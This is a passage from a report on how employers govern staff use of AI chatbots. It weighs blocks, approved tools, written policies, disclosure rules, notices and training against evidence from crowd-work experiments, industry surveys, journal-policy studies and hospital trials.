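Tailoring rules to each role makes them simpler for workers but creates more work for the employer. Ten roles with four rules each make 40 rules to keep up to date, instead of twelve. If an employer can't maintain them, old versions may stay in circulation, so it would do better to write separate rules only for the roles that use AI most.

None of the studies described here compared a short AI policy with a long one and recorded what workers then did. A trial that did so would need to count the same acts in both groups, such as card numbers entered, confidential documents pasted in and wrong prices sent to customers. If researchers counted only violations, the short policy could look better simply because it forbids less. For example, an agent who pastes in a supplier's manual breaks the twelve-clause policy but not the four rules. The trial would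 also need a third group given all twelve clauses in plainer words, because the four-rule rewrite changes the number of rules, the wording and the software at once.

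## Blocking AI tools and supplying approved ones

Even a clear rule against using a chatbot is hard to follow when that chatbot is by far the quickest way to do the job. An employer can make it slower to use, for instance by blocking its website on company computers, or supply an approved tool that is nearly as quick.

Suppose an analyst needs a summary of a long contract. Writing it herself takes 60 minutes, and using a public chatbot takes five. If her employer blocks the chatbot, she can still photograph the pages and use it on her own phone, which takes 15 minutes. An approved tool takes eight minutes, because she has to log in and convert the file first.

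| What the employer does | Quickest permitted way | Forbidden chatbot | Time saved by breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only forbids the chatbot | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Also blocks it | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Supplies an approved tool, no block | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Supplies an approved tool and blocks the chatbot | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | none |

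With these invented figures, most of the temptation to use the chatbot remains after the block because the permitted method is still so slow. A block that made using the chatbot take more than an hour would remove the temptation by itself, but the analyst would then have to write every summary by hand.

Researchers have tested obstacles in experiments. The evidence on approved tools is weaker, since it comes from surveys and network records.

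### An experiment with requests and obstacles

Crowd workers do short online tasks for small payments, so they earn more per hour if AI speeds them up. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then tested ways to prevent AI use on Prolific, a platform for research studies.

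In July 2023, the researchers asked 168 workers to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in at least 100 words. The researchers did not mention AI, and about a third of the workers appeared to use it. Later that month, they randomly divided 720 other workers into nine groups of about 80 and gave them the same task.

The groups received different instructions. Some workers read nothing about AI. Others read an indirect request to give the "best human generated responses possible" in their own words. The rest read that they must not use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring for it.

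The groups also differed in how easily they could move text into a chatbot. Some could copy and paste as usual, some saw the abstract only as an image, and some worked on a page that disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of AI use in each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
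| None | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| Indirect | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Direct | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

The often-quoted result that AI use fell by about half comes from combining the direct request with an obstacle. Together they reduced estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%, a fall of 43%. The direct request alone reduced it only from 27.6% to 24.0%, and the intervals for those two estimates overlap widely.

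Averages across the table are more reliable because each draws on about 240 people. The direct request lowered estimated AI use by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and the copying block by 7. All three effects were statistically significant. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The direct request also warned of monitoring, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the warning.

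### How sure the detection was

The researchers estimated AI use from the text of the summaries, without watching the workers' screens. They trained a program on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others generated by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They then used it to estimate the probability that each new summary was AI-generated. The table shows the average probability for each group.

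The program seems to have detected real AI use. In the first study, it had no information about whether workers had copied text, but it classed 55% of summaries as AI-generated when they had and only 9% when they had not. But a commercial detector, GPTZero, disagreed with it on about one summary in seven.

Because of detection errors, the true reduction could be larger or smaller than 43%. If false alarms added 5 percentage points to each estimate, use actually fell from 22.6% to 10.9%, or by 52%. If workers who faced obstacles retyped and reworded the chatbot's text, the program may have missed more of them, in which case the true reduction was smaller than 43%.

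The workers' own answers are even less reliable. Without an obstacle, the direct request reduced the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the program's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The most likely explanation is that the request discouraged people from admitting AI use more than it discouraged the use itself. An employer that bans a chatbot and then surveys its staff could likewise see reported use fall more than actual use.

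In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and their colleagues also found that workers who admitted using AI finished in 21.9% less time than the others. Where there was an obstacle to using AI, AI users were not faster by a statistically significant margin. That fits the idea that obstacles work by taking away the time saved, although the smaller groups also made a difference harder to detect.

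Even among summaries that appeared to be human, those written after the direct request retained fewer of the keywords that carried the essential facts. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Summaries that the program classified as AI-generated retained more keywords than the human ones, 40% compared with 31%. The researchers wanted to study human writing, but an employer usually wants a good summary, so this loss of quality counts against a ban.

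### Whether the effect held two years later

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested similar measures on 250 people in July and August 2025. Participants completed a survey about drones and privacy, and most versions took about five minutes. Xu and Malkin counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or said they had used AI.

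On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected four of the 50 participants who had received no instruction about AI (8%) of using it, and none of the 50 they had asked to agree not to use it. If the request had no effect, chance alone would put all four in the same group about 12% of the time. After correcting for their many comparisons, Xu and Malkin found the difference far from significant.

The researchers tested a copying block only on Mechanical Turk, where they suspected 84% of participants who could copy freely of using AI. Among participants who were blocked from copying, they estimated that at least 27.5% had used AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the block also removed the main sign of AI use. About 14% of the blocked participants left no keystroke records, which suggests that they had disabled the survey's tracking code and perhaps the block with it, and 29% gave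 useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to keep allowing copy and paste. That advice may not suit an office, because some of the study's participants may have been unlike most employers' staff. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the group without the block had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that organised groups were filling in surveys for money.

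The 2025 results show an effect in the same direction as the 2023 results but don't confirm its size. Asking people not to use AI may reduce use, and obstacles probably do, but neither reliably stops people who are determined to use it. Both can also make the work worse.

Obstacles can also become outdated. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested the survey on three browser agents, which fill in web pages for their users. The copying block stopped Perplexity's agent in all 30 runs because it pasted its answers. Anthropic's Claude, which typed its answers, completed 18 of 30 runs with the block and 17 of 30 without it. Claude refused all 30 times when the survey included the written request. Google's Gemini refused every version of the survey.

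None of these participants had an approved AI tool, so the experiments correspond to the first two rows of the analyst's table. The participants also had no manager and no job to lose. A salaried employee has more reason to obey a ban, but can also use a phone to get around a block.

### Blocking in companies

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling employees' use of online services, reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. The average organisation blocks ten that its staff are trying to use. The apps blocked most often are ZeroGPT, which checks whether AI wrote a text, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

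Netskope considers these blocks very effective. Over a year, the number of AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But most new apps would probably have attracted few users even without blocks. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai has bought. On average, each of the four most popular AI apps reaches more than 20% of an organisation's users, but the share drops below 5% after the tenth app and is close to zero by the thirtieth.

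A worker who can't open DeepSeek can usually do the same task in another chatbot, so blocking one tool may not slow her down much. If the employer blocks every chatbot, she has to work by hand or use a chatbot on her phone, where Netskope's software may not detect it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published guidance on shadow AI on 7 September 2026. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The NCSC advises employers to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it.

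CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports the NCSC's view that staff often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or because policies are unclear or too restrictive. The NCSC recommends finding out why people use such tools and supplying secure alternatives where appropriate. This advice is based on experience rather than on measurements of what happens when an employer follows it.

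### Do approved tools replace personal ones?

The finding that most challenges that advice comes from Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to employers. In its survey, 88% of employees who had AI tools from their employer also used personal AI tools for business tasks, often to save time. The survey covered 12,004 people in 40 countries, according to the website State of AI. Gartner reports a similar figure, 86%, for Australian employees whose jobs require AI use.

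People who used both personal and employer-provided tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only their employer's. This may be because personal tools were faster, or because enthusiasts both try more tools and save more time. Some employers allow personal tools for work that involves no confidential data, so the 88% is not a violation rate.

Network records give a more favourable picture of approved tools. Among AI users at organisations Netskope monitors, the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share who switched between the two rose from 4% to 9%. The data run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie.

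These percentages don't account for growth in the number of AI users, which Netskope reports tripled in the average organisation. If a company went from 100 AI users to 300 while the share with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, the number with personal accounts would rise from 78 to 141.

Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports Netskope data showing that the share of people in Europe actively using AI apps rose from 35% to 65% in a year. Use of personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, while use of managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%. If the account figures are shares of AI users, as they are in Netskope's global report, about 28% of everyone monitored used a personal AI account at both the start and end of that year.

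The managed accounts may therefore have served mostly people who were new to AI, while existing users kept their personal accounts. Or many existing users may have switched to managed accounts while some newcomers opened personal ones. Personal use might also have grown much faster without approved tools. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow the same employees before and after an approved tool arrived, ideally in a company that gave it to some randomly chosen teams first.

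Netskope and Gartner also disagree about how many people use both managed and personal accounts. By Netskope's figures, about 15% of people with managed accounts also used personal ones (9 in every 62), against Gartner's 88%. Netskope's software may miss personal phones and home computers, and its clients have paid to control this kind of use. A survey can capture use on any device, however occasional. The true figure for regular use probably lies between the two, but neither source shows where.

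In the LayerX data, 47% of AI conversations at work took place on personal accounts. The data are a snapshot, so they cannot show a trend. Akamai and Netskope both sell products to control such use, so they benefit when employers worry about it. Netskope's report of a falling share is therefore more credible than if it had reported only bad news.

### What an approved tool has to match

Workers compare the approved tool with the one they already use, often when they are in a hurry. In Microsoft's British survey, 41% said they used unapproved tools because they were accustomed to them in their personal lives, while 28% said their company provided no approved option. Supplying an approved tool directly addresses only the second reason.

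The time a tool takes includes everything an analyst has to do before and after the AI answers. If the approved tool makes her log in twice and split a contract into three files, she may choose a public chatbot that runs the same model. The consultancy DNV recommends in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* that the approved service be easier to reach than the unapproved one.

The quality of the answers matters too, and DNV warns that corporate services may lag behind consumer versions. A worker who has to correct a worse draft may lose more time than she saved by following the rule. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that about 23% of workers surveyed did not believe employer-provided AI tools always gave reliable information. No AI tool is always reliable, so the same workers might have said this about their own chatbots. Another 17% did not believe employer-provided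 tools protected their privacy. Better answers would not reassure someone who prefers her own account because her manager cannot read it.

The employer's approved tool has the best chance of beating a public chatbot if it can access company data. If it can search the company's contracts and order records, the analyst has nothing to upload and less to explain. But access adds risk when the tool is an agent because, as the NCSC warns, an attacker who takes control of the agent can reach everything it can.

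When a company buys the business version of a chatbot its staff already use, they don't have to learn a new tool, but they can confuse that version with a free or personal one. Rowe reports in *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* that in a survey of 2,000 British and American respondents for the security company BlackFog, 34% admitted using free versions of tools their company had approved. The free version may look almost the same but give the supplier different rights over the data. Akamai reports that 14.4% of the conversations people held under a work email address ran on a personal subscription. A worker in that position could easily believe she is complying because she logged in with her company address.

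A narrow block makes sense here. An employer that pays for a chatbot can stop company computers from logging in to personal accounts on the same service. Workers keep the tool they like, and the approved version is the easiest one to open.

Moving people to an approved tool does not make them follow the data rule. Netskope detected twice as many incidents of staff sending sensitive data to AI apps as a year earlier. The number of prompts rose sixfold, so detected incidents per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope thinks the real increase in incidents was larger, because half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps and so could miss many leaks.

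### When approval takes too long

An approved tool that matched the alternatives in January may be worse than them by June. A worker who asks for a better one and follows the rules loses time while she waits for her employer to answer. If the better tool would save her two hours a week, she loses 24 hours during a twelve-week review, and she can avoid that loss by opening a personal account.

The NCSC described the same problem in July 2023, before most employers had an AI policy. Its *Shadow IT* guidance lists slow or ineffective request procedures and approved services that lack a needed function among the common reasons staff use unapproved software. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the agency, in its 2026 document, expects staff to keep adopting AI services "before [employers] have had time to assess them".

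An employer could not review every AI app in advance, since Netskope's list of them grew by about 25 a week. But the average organisation used only eight, so a small team could prioritise the tools that staff request.

The NCSC's older guidance suggests giving people quick, controlled access to unusual services and tightening the controls as needed. For AI, that could mean approving a new tool within a day for use with public information, but requiring a full review before anyone uses it with confidential data. A recruiter could try a transcription tool on a public webinar that afternoon, but would have to wait for the review before using it on recordings of job interviews.

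The guidance also advises employers not to blame staff who resorted to unapproved tools, because if they are blamed, their colleagues will hide what they use. An employer that punishes the recruiter for asking about a tool she has already tried will receive fewer requests, and may wrongly conclude that staff are satisfied with the approved tool.

### When a ban is justified

Some data are too sensitive for any outside tool, even one the employer has approved for other work. A hospital may hold the address of a patient hiding from a violent relative, and a software company may know of a security flaw it has not yet fixed. Consumer AI services may store what people enter or use it to improve the service. A contract with a supplier can forbid this, but the data could still leak, and the contract would not make them secret again.

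Even excellent compliance may not be enough for data like these. If staff work with such files 200 times a year and follow the rule 99% of the time, two files still leave the company each year. In the crowd-work experiment, combining the direct request with an obstacle cut estimated AI use by less than half. An employer should therefore secure the data itself instead of relying on a list of blocked websites, for instance by keeping the files on a system that has no internet connection and prevents copying to other computers.

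Expertise is a poor substitute for blocking public AI tools. Akamai describes press reports from early 2026 that a US government official had put internal documents from the US cybersecurity agency into a public AI tool. The documents were unclassified but not meant for public systems. Akamai calls the incident a mistake by a highly trained user doing routine analysis.

An employer can also ban a tool temporarily while assessing it. In 2023, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advised public bodies to adopt generative AI only for a clearly defined business need and after a risk assessment, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2023). Assessing a tool before allowing it is reasonable if the assessment has a deadline, because otherwise staff face the same wait as with any slow approval.

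An employer that bans outside AI tools can still run an openly available model on its own computers, which keeps the data within the organisation. That model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it can still save a lot of time for staff who would otherwise work by hand. Many companies instead use models through large cloud suppliers. Netskope found that 33% of organisations used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. This arrangement gives the employer more control but still sends data to an outside company.

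## Written policies and posted guidance

Publishing a rule is the cheapest step an employer can take on AI. Unlike a block or an approved tool, a policy page or sign doesn't change how long the work takes, so it can change behaviour only if people read it and act on it.

A notice, like a safety warning, can fail at any step between a worker seeing it and acting on it. Suppose an employer emails staff a link to a new rule against pasting personal data into chatbots. The table uses invented figures to track 100 workers who would otherwise have pasted the data in.

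| Step | Share who get past it | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| See the email | 90% | 90 |
| Read the rule | 50% | 45 |
| Understand it | 80% | 36 |
| Remember it when it applies | 50% | 18 |
| Follow it | 60% | 11 |

The email changes what 11 of the 100 workers do. Making sure that all 100 saw it would raise that number only to 12. An on-screen reminder whenever the rule applied would double it to about 22, at least until workers stopped noticing the reminder. In reality the steps overlap, since someone who reads policies carefully is probably also more willing to follow them. Employers can't assume even the first step will happen, since nearly a fifth of the employees whom Gillespie and colleagues surveyed did not know whether they had an AI policy.

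### What journals' AI policies changed

Scientific publishing provides large-scale evidence of what written AI rules achieve. After ChatGPT's release, publishers such as Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley told authors how they could use AI and what they had to declare. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025.

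In January 2025, about 70% of the journals studied had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 journals had no policy the researchers could identify. From 2023, AI-assisted writing increased sharply in journals with and without policies, at rates that did not differ significantly.

He and Bu estimated AI use from the words in the papers' abstracts, because chatbots use some adjectives far more often than people do. Their method treats each group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text:

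observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the share of AI text. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI-written ones and 3% of those published this month. An α of 20% fits these figures. The real method uses all the adjectives at once and picks the α that makes the observed words most probable.

The result is an estimate for a group of papers and can't be used to identify which authors used AI. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends, while results from the commercial detector ZeroGPT matched less closely. He and Bu acknowledge that all of these methods can misclassify formulaic technical prose as AI text. But these errors should affect journals with and without policies about equally, so they matter less for the comparison than for the estimated level of AI use.

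Nearly all the policies permit AI and ask authors to declare it, and 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing. An author who has a chatbot polish her paper and says so has complied, so the growth in AI-assisted writing is not itself a sign that authors broke the rules. The paper's title therefore faults most of these policies for failing to limit AI-assisted writing, which they were not written to do.

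The comparison also isn't randomised, because the journals chose whether to have a policy. Those that did may differ from the rest in their subjects, publishers and authors. He and Bu repeated the comparison within separate fields, groups of countries and levels of open access, and again found no significant differences, which makes it less likely that some of these factors explain the result.

A harder problem is that the study lacks the dates when journals adopted their policies. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, although it published most of its papers in the study before then. Including those papers makes journals with and without policies look more alike. Authors also move between journals. A chemist whose paper one journal rejects will send the same manuscript to another, and a rule she read on a large publisher's website may affect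 how she writes for every journal.

The test drew on 5.2 million papers but compared only about 30 monthly growth rates per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Seventy-six disclosures

Disclosure is a better test of these policies because most of them require it. He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements that AI had helped with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in a thousand, contained such a statement.

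The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. At that point, the researchers estimated, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

The one-in-40 figure doesn't measure compliance, because some of the papers appeared in journals without a disclosure rule and authors may have finished others before the rule existed. The search also covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it would have missed disclosures made in a cover letter or on the submission form, where a few journals ask for them. But even if the search had found only one disclosure in ten, three-quarters of the papers with signs of AI use would still have lacked one.

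Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with AI policies. About 70% of all the journals had one, so the share would be roughly the same if the policies made no difference. This comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others. He and Bu think the policies may be guiding some researchers towards disclosure. The rising disclosure rate is consistent with that, but authors may also have become more open for other reasons.

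### The penalty for honesty

The main drawback of disclosing AI use is that readers may think less of the person who discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the finding held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

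Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the penalty. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to lower legitimacy, meaning that people see work done with AI as less proper.

In the decision rule for compliance, the personal benefit of following a rule is usually positive or zero, but for a disclosure rule it can be negative. Suppose a consultant expects to lose £50 worth of a client's goodwill if she admits using AI, and £200 worth if she says nothing and the client finds out. She does better by staying silent as long as she thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%.

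*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers' summary from the University of Arizona, reports that being exposed later for using AI erodes trust more than disclosing it does. That gives the consultant a reason to be honest, but a weak one if nobody is likely to find out. The summary also acknowledges that the loss of trust from disclosing may fade as AI becomes more common.

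*Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, varied how much detail an article gave about its use of AI and found that not every disclosure lowered trust. Clients paying for a consultant's judgement may respond differently from news readers, but the result suggests that an employer should test the wording of its disclosure line before requiring it on every report.

Some workers fear losing access to an AI tool more than losing trust. In interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals for *“Game Changer” or “Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance”?* (2025), one participant who benefited greatly from AI told their employer about it only in general terms, because details might lead to new restrictions. A sales assistant who expects the IT department to ban whatever she reports would have the same reason to keep quiet.

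These fears seem to be common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, where a client or manager would most want to know about it.

A disclosure rule that few people obey penalizes only those who disclose. If one consultant in ten declares her use of AI, clients will compare her with nine colleagues who appear to have written everything themselves. An employer can avoid this by automatically adding the same disclosure to every report. Clients may then trust the firm a little less, but nobody gains by hiding AI use. Clients also learn less from the disclosure, because it appears on every report, whether a chatbot drafted it or a person wrote it alone.

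### Do authors know what to disclose?

As a more innocent explanation for the 76 disclosures, He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the new policies well and that it is still unclear how much AI use requires a formal declaration.

The *Journal of World Prehistory* tells authors who use AI tools in writing a manuscript to say which tool they used and how. Read literally, this rule covers using a chatbot to correct three prepositions. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* makes this disclosure optional. A researcher who writes for several journals could reasonably conclude that nobody expects her to declare an AI language check.

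The method He and Bu used can't distinguish papers that AI polished from papers that it largely wrote, so some of the missing disclosures probably come from authors who believed they had nothing to declare. Under this report's definitions, those omissions are errors rather than violations.

A journal could test whether authors fail to disclose AI use because they are unsure what to disclose or because they fear the penalty. It could ask half of its authors, chosen at random, a yes-or-no question on the submission form, such as "Did AI write or rewrite any sentence in this paper?" If they had been unsure, many more of them would answer yes. If they had been afraid, many would answer no, and the gap between declared and estimated use would remain. Both causes probably contribute, since a worried author can use a vague rule as an excuse to say nothing.

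The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* doesn't ask authors to disclose AI use because its editors cannot screen for it consistently. This policy gives up some information, but it avoids penalizing only the authors who answer honestly.

### Signs that mentioned patients

Published rules and notices sometimes work. A seven-word sign changed behaviour in an American hospital (Grant and Hofmann, 2011, *It's Not All About Me*).

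In their first experiment, they randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients". The third, which hospital managers had written, read "Gel in, wash out." Cleaning staff who did not know the hypothesis weighed the bags of soap and gel to measure how much people used in the two weeks before the signs went up and the two weeks after.

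| Sign | Share of soap or gel used before | Share used after |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions patients | 37% | 54% |
| Mentions "you" | 35% | 34% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38% | 40% |

Only the sign about patients made a significant difference, raising gel use by about 45%. But the bags could not show who used the gel, and visitors may have used some of it.

The second experiment dealt with that problem by having trained nurses secretly watch staff in eight hospital units. The researchers matched the units in pairs and put the sign about patients in one unit of each pair and the sign about "you" in the other. Compliance rose from 81% to 89% in the units with the sign about patients and stayed at 80% in the others.

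With only four units per sign, one energetic head nurse could have produced part of the difference. Both experiments also ended only two weeks after the signs went up. Grant and Hofmann warn that the effects of hand-cleaning campaigns often fade and suggest changing the messages regularly.

The managers' slogan resembles many AI rules because it tells people what to do without giving a reason. The successful sign named the person who would suffer if staff didn't comply. It also hung above the dispenser, where staff could follow it in seconds, whereas a policy page on the intranet is far from where the work happens.

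An employer could easily word an AI rule the same way. "This sheet shows what your colleagues earn" gives a payroll clerk a reason to keep the sheet out of a chatbot, whereas "Do not enter confidential data" gives only an instruction. The wording may not work as well as it does on the sign for nurses, because a nurse is about to touch the patient the sign mentions, while the clerk will probably never learn whether anyone saw her colleagues' salaries.

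### Signed promises about antibiotics

Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing*, tested a different kind of poster. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that the drugs cannot cure, even though this goes against guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned 14 clinicians at five Los Angeles clinics either to display a poster in their examination rooms for 12 weeks or to carry on as usual. The poster was a letter to patients with the clinician's photograph and signature. In it, the clinician explained why antibiotics often don't help and promised not to prescribe them when they would probably do more harm than good.

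| Group | Inappropriate prescribing before | During the 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| No poster | 42.8% | 52.7% |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 19.7 percentage points among clinicians with a poster, relative to those without one. Half of that difference comes from an increase in the comparison group during the cold and flu season. Counting this increase as part of the effect assumes that the poster group would have seen the same increase without the posters. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable, but it is less secure with seven clinicians in each group. The review *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 33.4 points, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

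Meeker and colleagues note that earlier posters without a personal commitment produced weak or negative results. They think their poster worked because people want to act consistently with their public promises. It may also have helped by giving patients an explanation before they asked for a prescription.

A much larger trial in England did not reproduce the result. Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020), in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, randomly assigned 196 practices or small practice groups to carry on as usual, display similar posters, or display posters and play a recorded message about antibiotics to patients who phoned for an appointment. Over six months, practices with posters alone dispensed about 6 more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients than the comparison group, from a baseline of 463. The confidence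 interval ran from 10 fewer to 21 more.

The English researchers counted all antibiotics, including those that patients needed, which would dilute any effect, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. The researchers cite estimates that 46% of antibiotics in English general practice are for respiratory infections, and that as many as half of those may be unnecessary. The Californian posters cut inappropriate prescribing to roughly 37% below what it would otherwise have been. An equal effect in England would have prevented about 39 items per 1,000 patients if half of the respiratory prescriptions were unnecessary, or about 20 if only a quarter were. Both figures are well outside the confidence interval.

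Sallis and colleagues suggest two better explanations. The English doctors did not sign their posters, and the researchers arranged everything remotely, so an assistant may have supplied a doctor's photograph without the doctor reading the text. English appointments also usually last 10 minutes, compared with 20 in the United States, so a doctor who meant to keep the promise may not have had time to explain to a disappointed patient why they weren't getting a prescription.

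The effect of public promises may also wear off. In a trial described in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, doctors committed to ordering fewer unnecessary scans for back pain, but the effect was small and did not last beyond three months.

The two poster trials suggest that a commitment to follow an AI rule works only if someone actually makes it and has enough time to keep it. An analyst could sign a line on her reports promising that she has checked every date against the contract. Her clients could then hold her to it, which they can't do with a policy they have never seen. But if she has only twenty minutes for a forty-page contract, she will have to break her promise or miss the deadline.

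The recorded phone message in England was associated with about 18 fewer items per 1,000 patients in a secondary analysis that separated its effect from that of the posters. This result is tentative because the main comparison, which tested the message and posters together, found no significant effect. But the message went to the people whose expectations put pressure on the doctor. An employer could do the same by telling clients that an AI-assisted summary takes half a day because a person checks it.

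### Notices when a worker presses "send"

People see a sign above a dispenser just before they should act. A notice about a data rule would have the same timing if it appeared when a worker was about to send text to a chatbot. In chemistry experiments by Wogalter and colleagues, a warning worked better in the task instructions than on a wall, which also suggests putting the notice inside the tool.

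Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested such a notice on ten computer science students. The students used a copy of ChatGPT to summarise documents, sort complaints and draft emails. They did not know the study was about privacy. The documents contained names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details.

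Students saw no notice in the first session, and eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send one of six kinds of personal data. It listed the data and let the student remove each item, make it less specific or replace it with a fake. Eight students used the panel to anonymise at least some of the data, although they could have ignored it and sent the message unchanged.

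The students' comments suggest that the buttons mattered as much as the warning. One said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything, but the panel made it easy to click on all the items. Another avoided fake names because he would have to change them back in the chatbot's answer. Both considered how much effort it took to protect the data, much as workers consider how much effort it takes to follow a rule.

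The test was small, and the panel always came second, so practice with the tasks could explain part of the change. The panel also detected every item of the six kinds in the documents, which commercial software would not manage with real files. It was designed to ignore other sensitive details, such as bank account numbers. Four students noticed or suspected some of these but did not try to remove them. Only one looked for data that the panel had missed.

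A notice can therefore make people less careful about whatever it doesn't mention. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same problem with notices on a chatbot's answers. For two weeks, 45 frequent users had a browser extension that checked each answer for faults such as overconfidence or invented facts. It recorded the faults silently in the first week and displayed them in the second.

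Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or corrected 8.7% of the flagged answers when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures cover only the users' next message to the chatbot, so they exclude fact-checking on other websites. But users did not report more checking elsewhere during the second week, and one felt more comfortable trusting answers without a flag.

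The extension flagged about 44% of answers, and users judged a third of the flags they rated to be unhelpful. With so many answers flagged, people have little idea which ones deserve their time.

Helping people remove personal data may work better than warning them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) studied 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed on a sensitive topic. Some could not edit the transcript afterwards, some could edit it themselves, and some could edit it with AI help. The AI help reduced the amount of personal data people disclosed. For an employer, though, editing after the interview would be too late, because the chatbot's supplier would already have the data.

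Research on prescribing suggests that requiring an answer can also strengthen a notice. Jason Doctor and Daniella Meeker, in *Behavioral Interventions to Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, report an 18-month pilot trial of three kinds of computer prompt. The most successful prompt asked clinicians to justify an antibiotic while they were entering the patient's information. In a larger trial in 2016, prompts that only suggested other treatments did not significantly reduce prescribing. Turner, a doctor who summarised that trial for colleagues, commented that information alone rarely changes behaviour.

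A chatbot could use the same approach when a payroll clerk pastes in a salary sheet. It could tell her that the sheet contains 214 names and offer to remove them with one click. If she wanted to keep them, it could ask for a written reason, which would make following the data rule faster than breaking it.

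## What training changes

A button that strips 214 names from a salary sheet protects them only in a chatbot the employer controls. Anywhere else, the payroll clerk has to know the data rule and how to follow it, which employers try to teach through training. In large computer security trials, common kinds of training barely changed what people did. Research on workplace safety is more encouraging, perhaps because much of it tested a different kind of training.

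### From knowing a rule to following it

Training can change a payroll clerk's knowledge, skills, intentions and behaviour. She may know that names must not go into a chatbot, be able to remove them and any identifying job titles quickly, and intend to do so next time. But people are protected only if she actually removes these details, and she may have to do it with ten minutes left before the monthly payroll closes.

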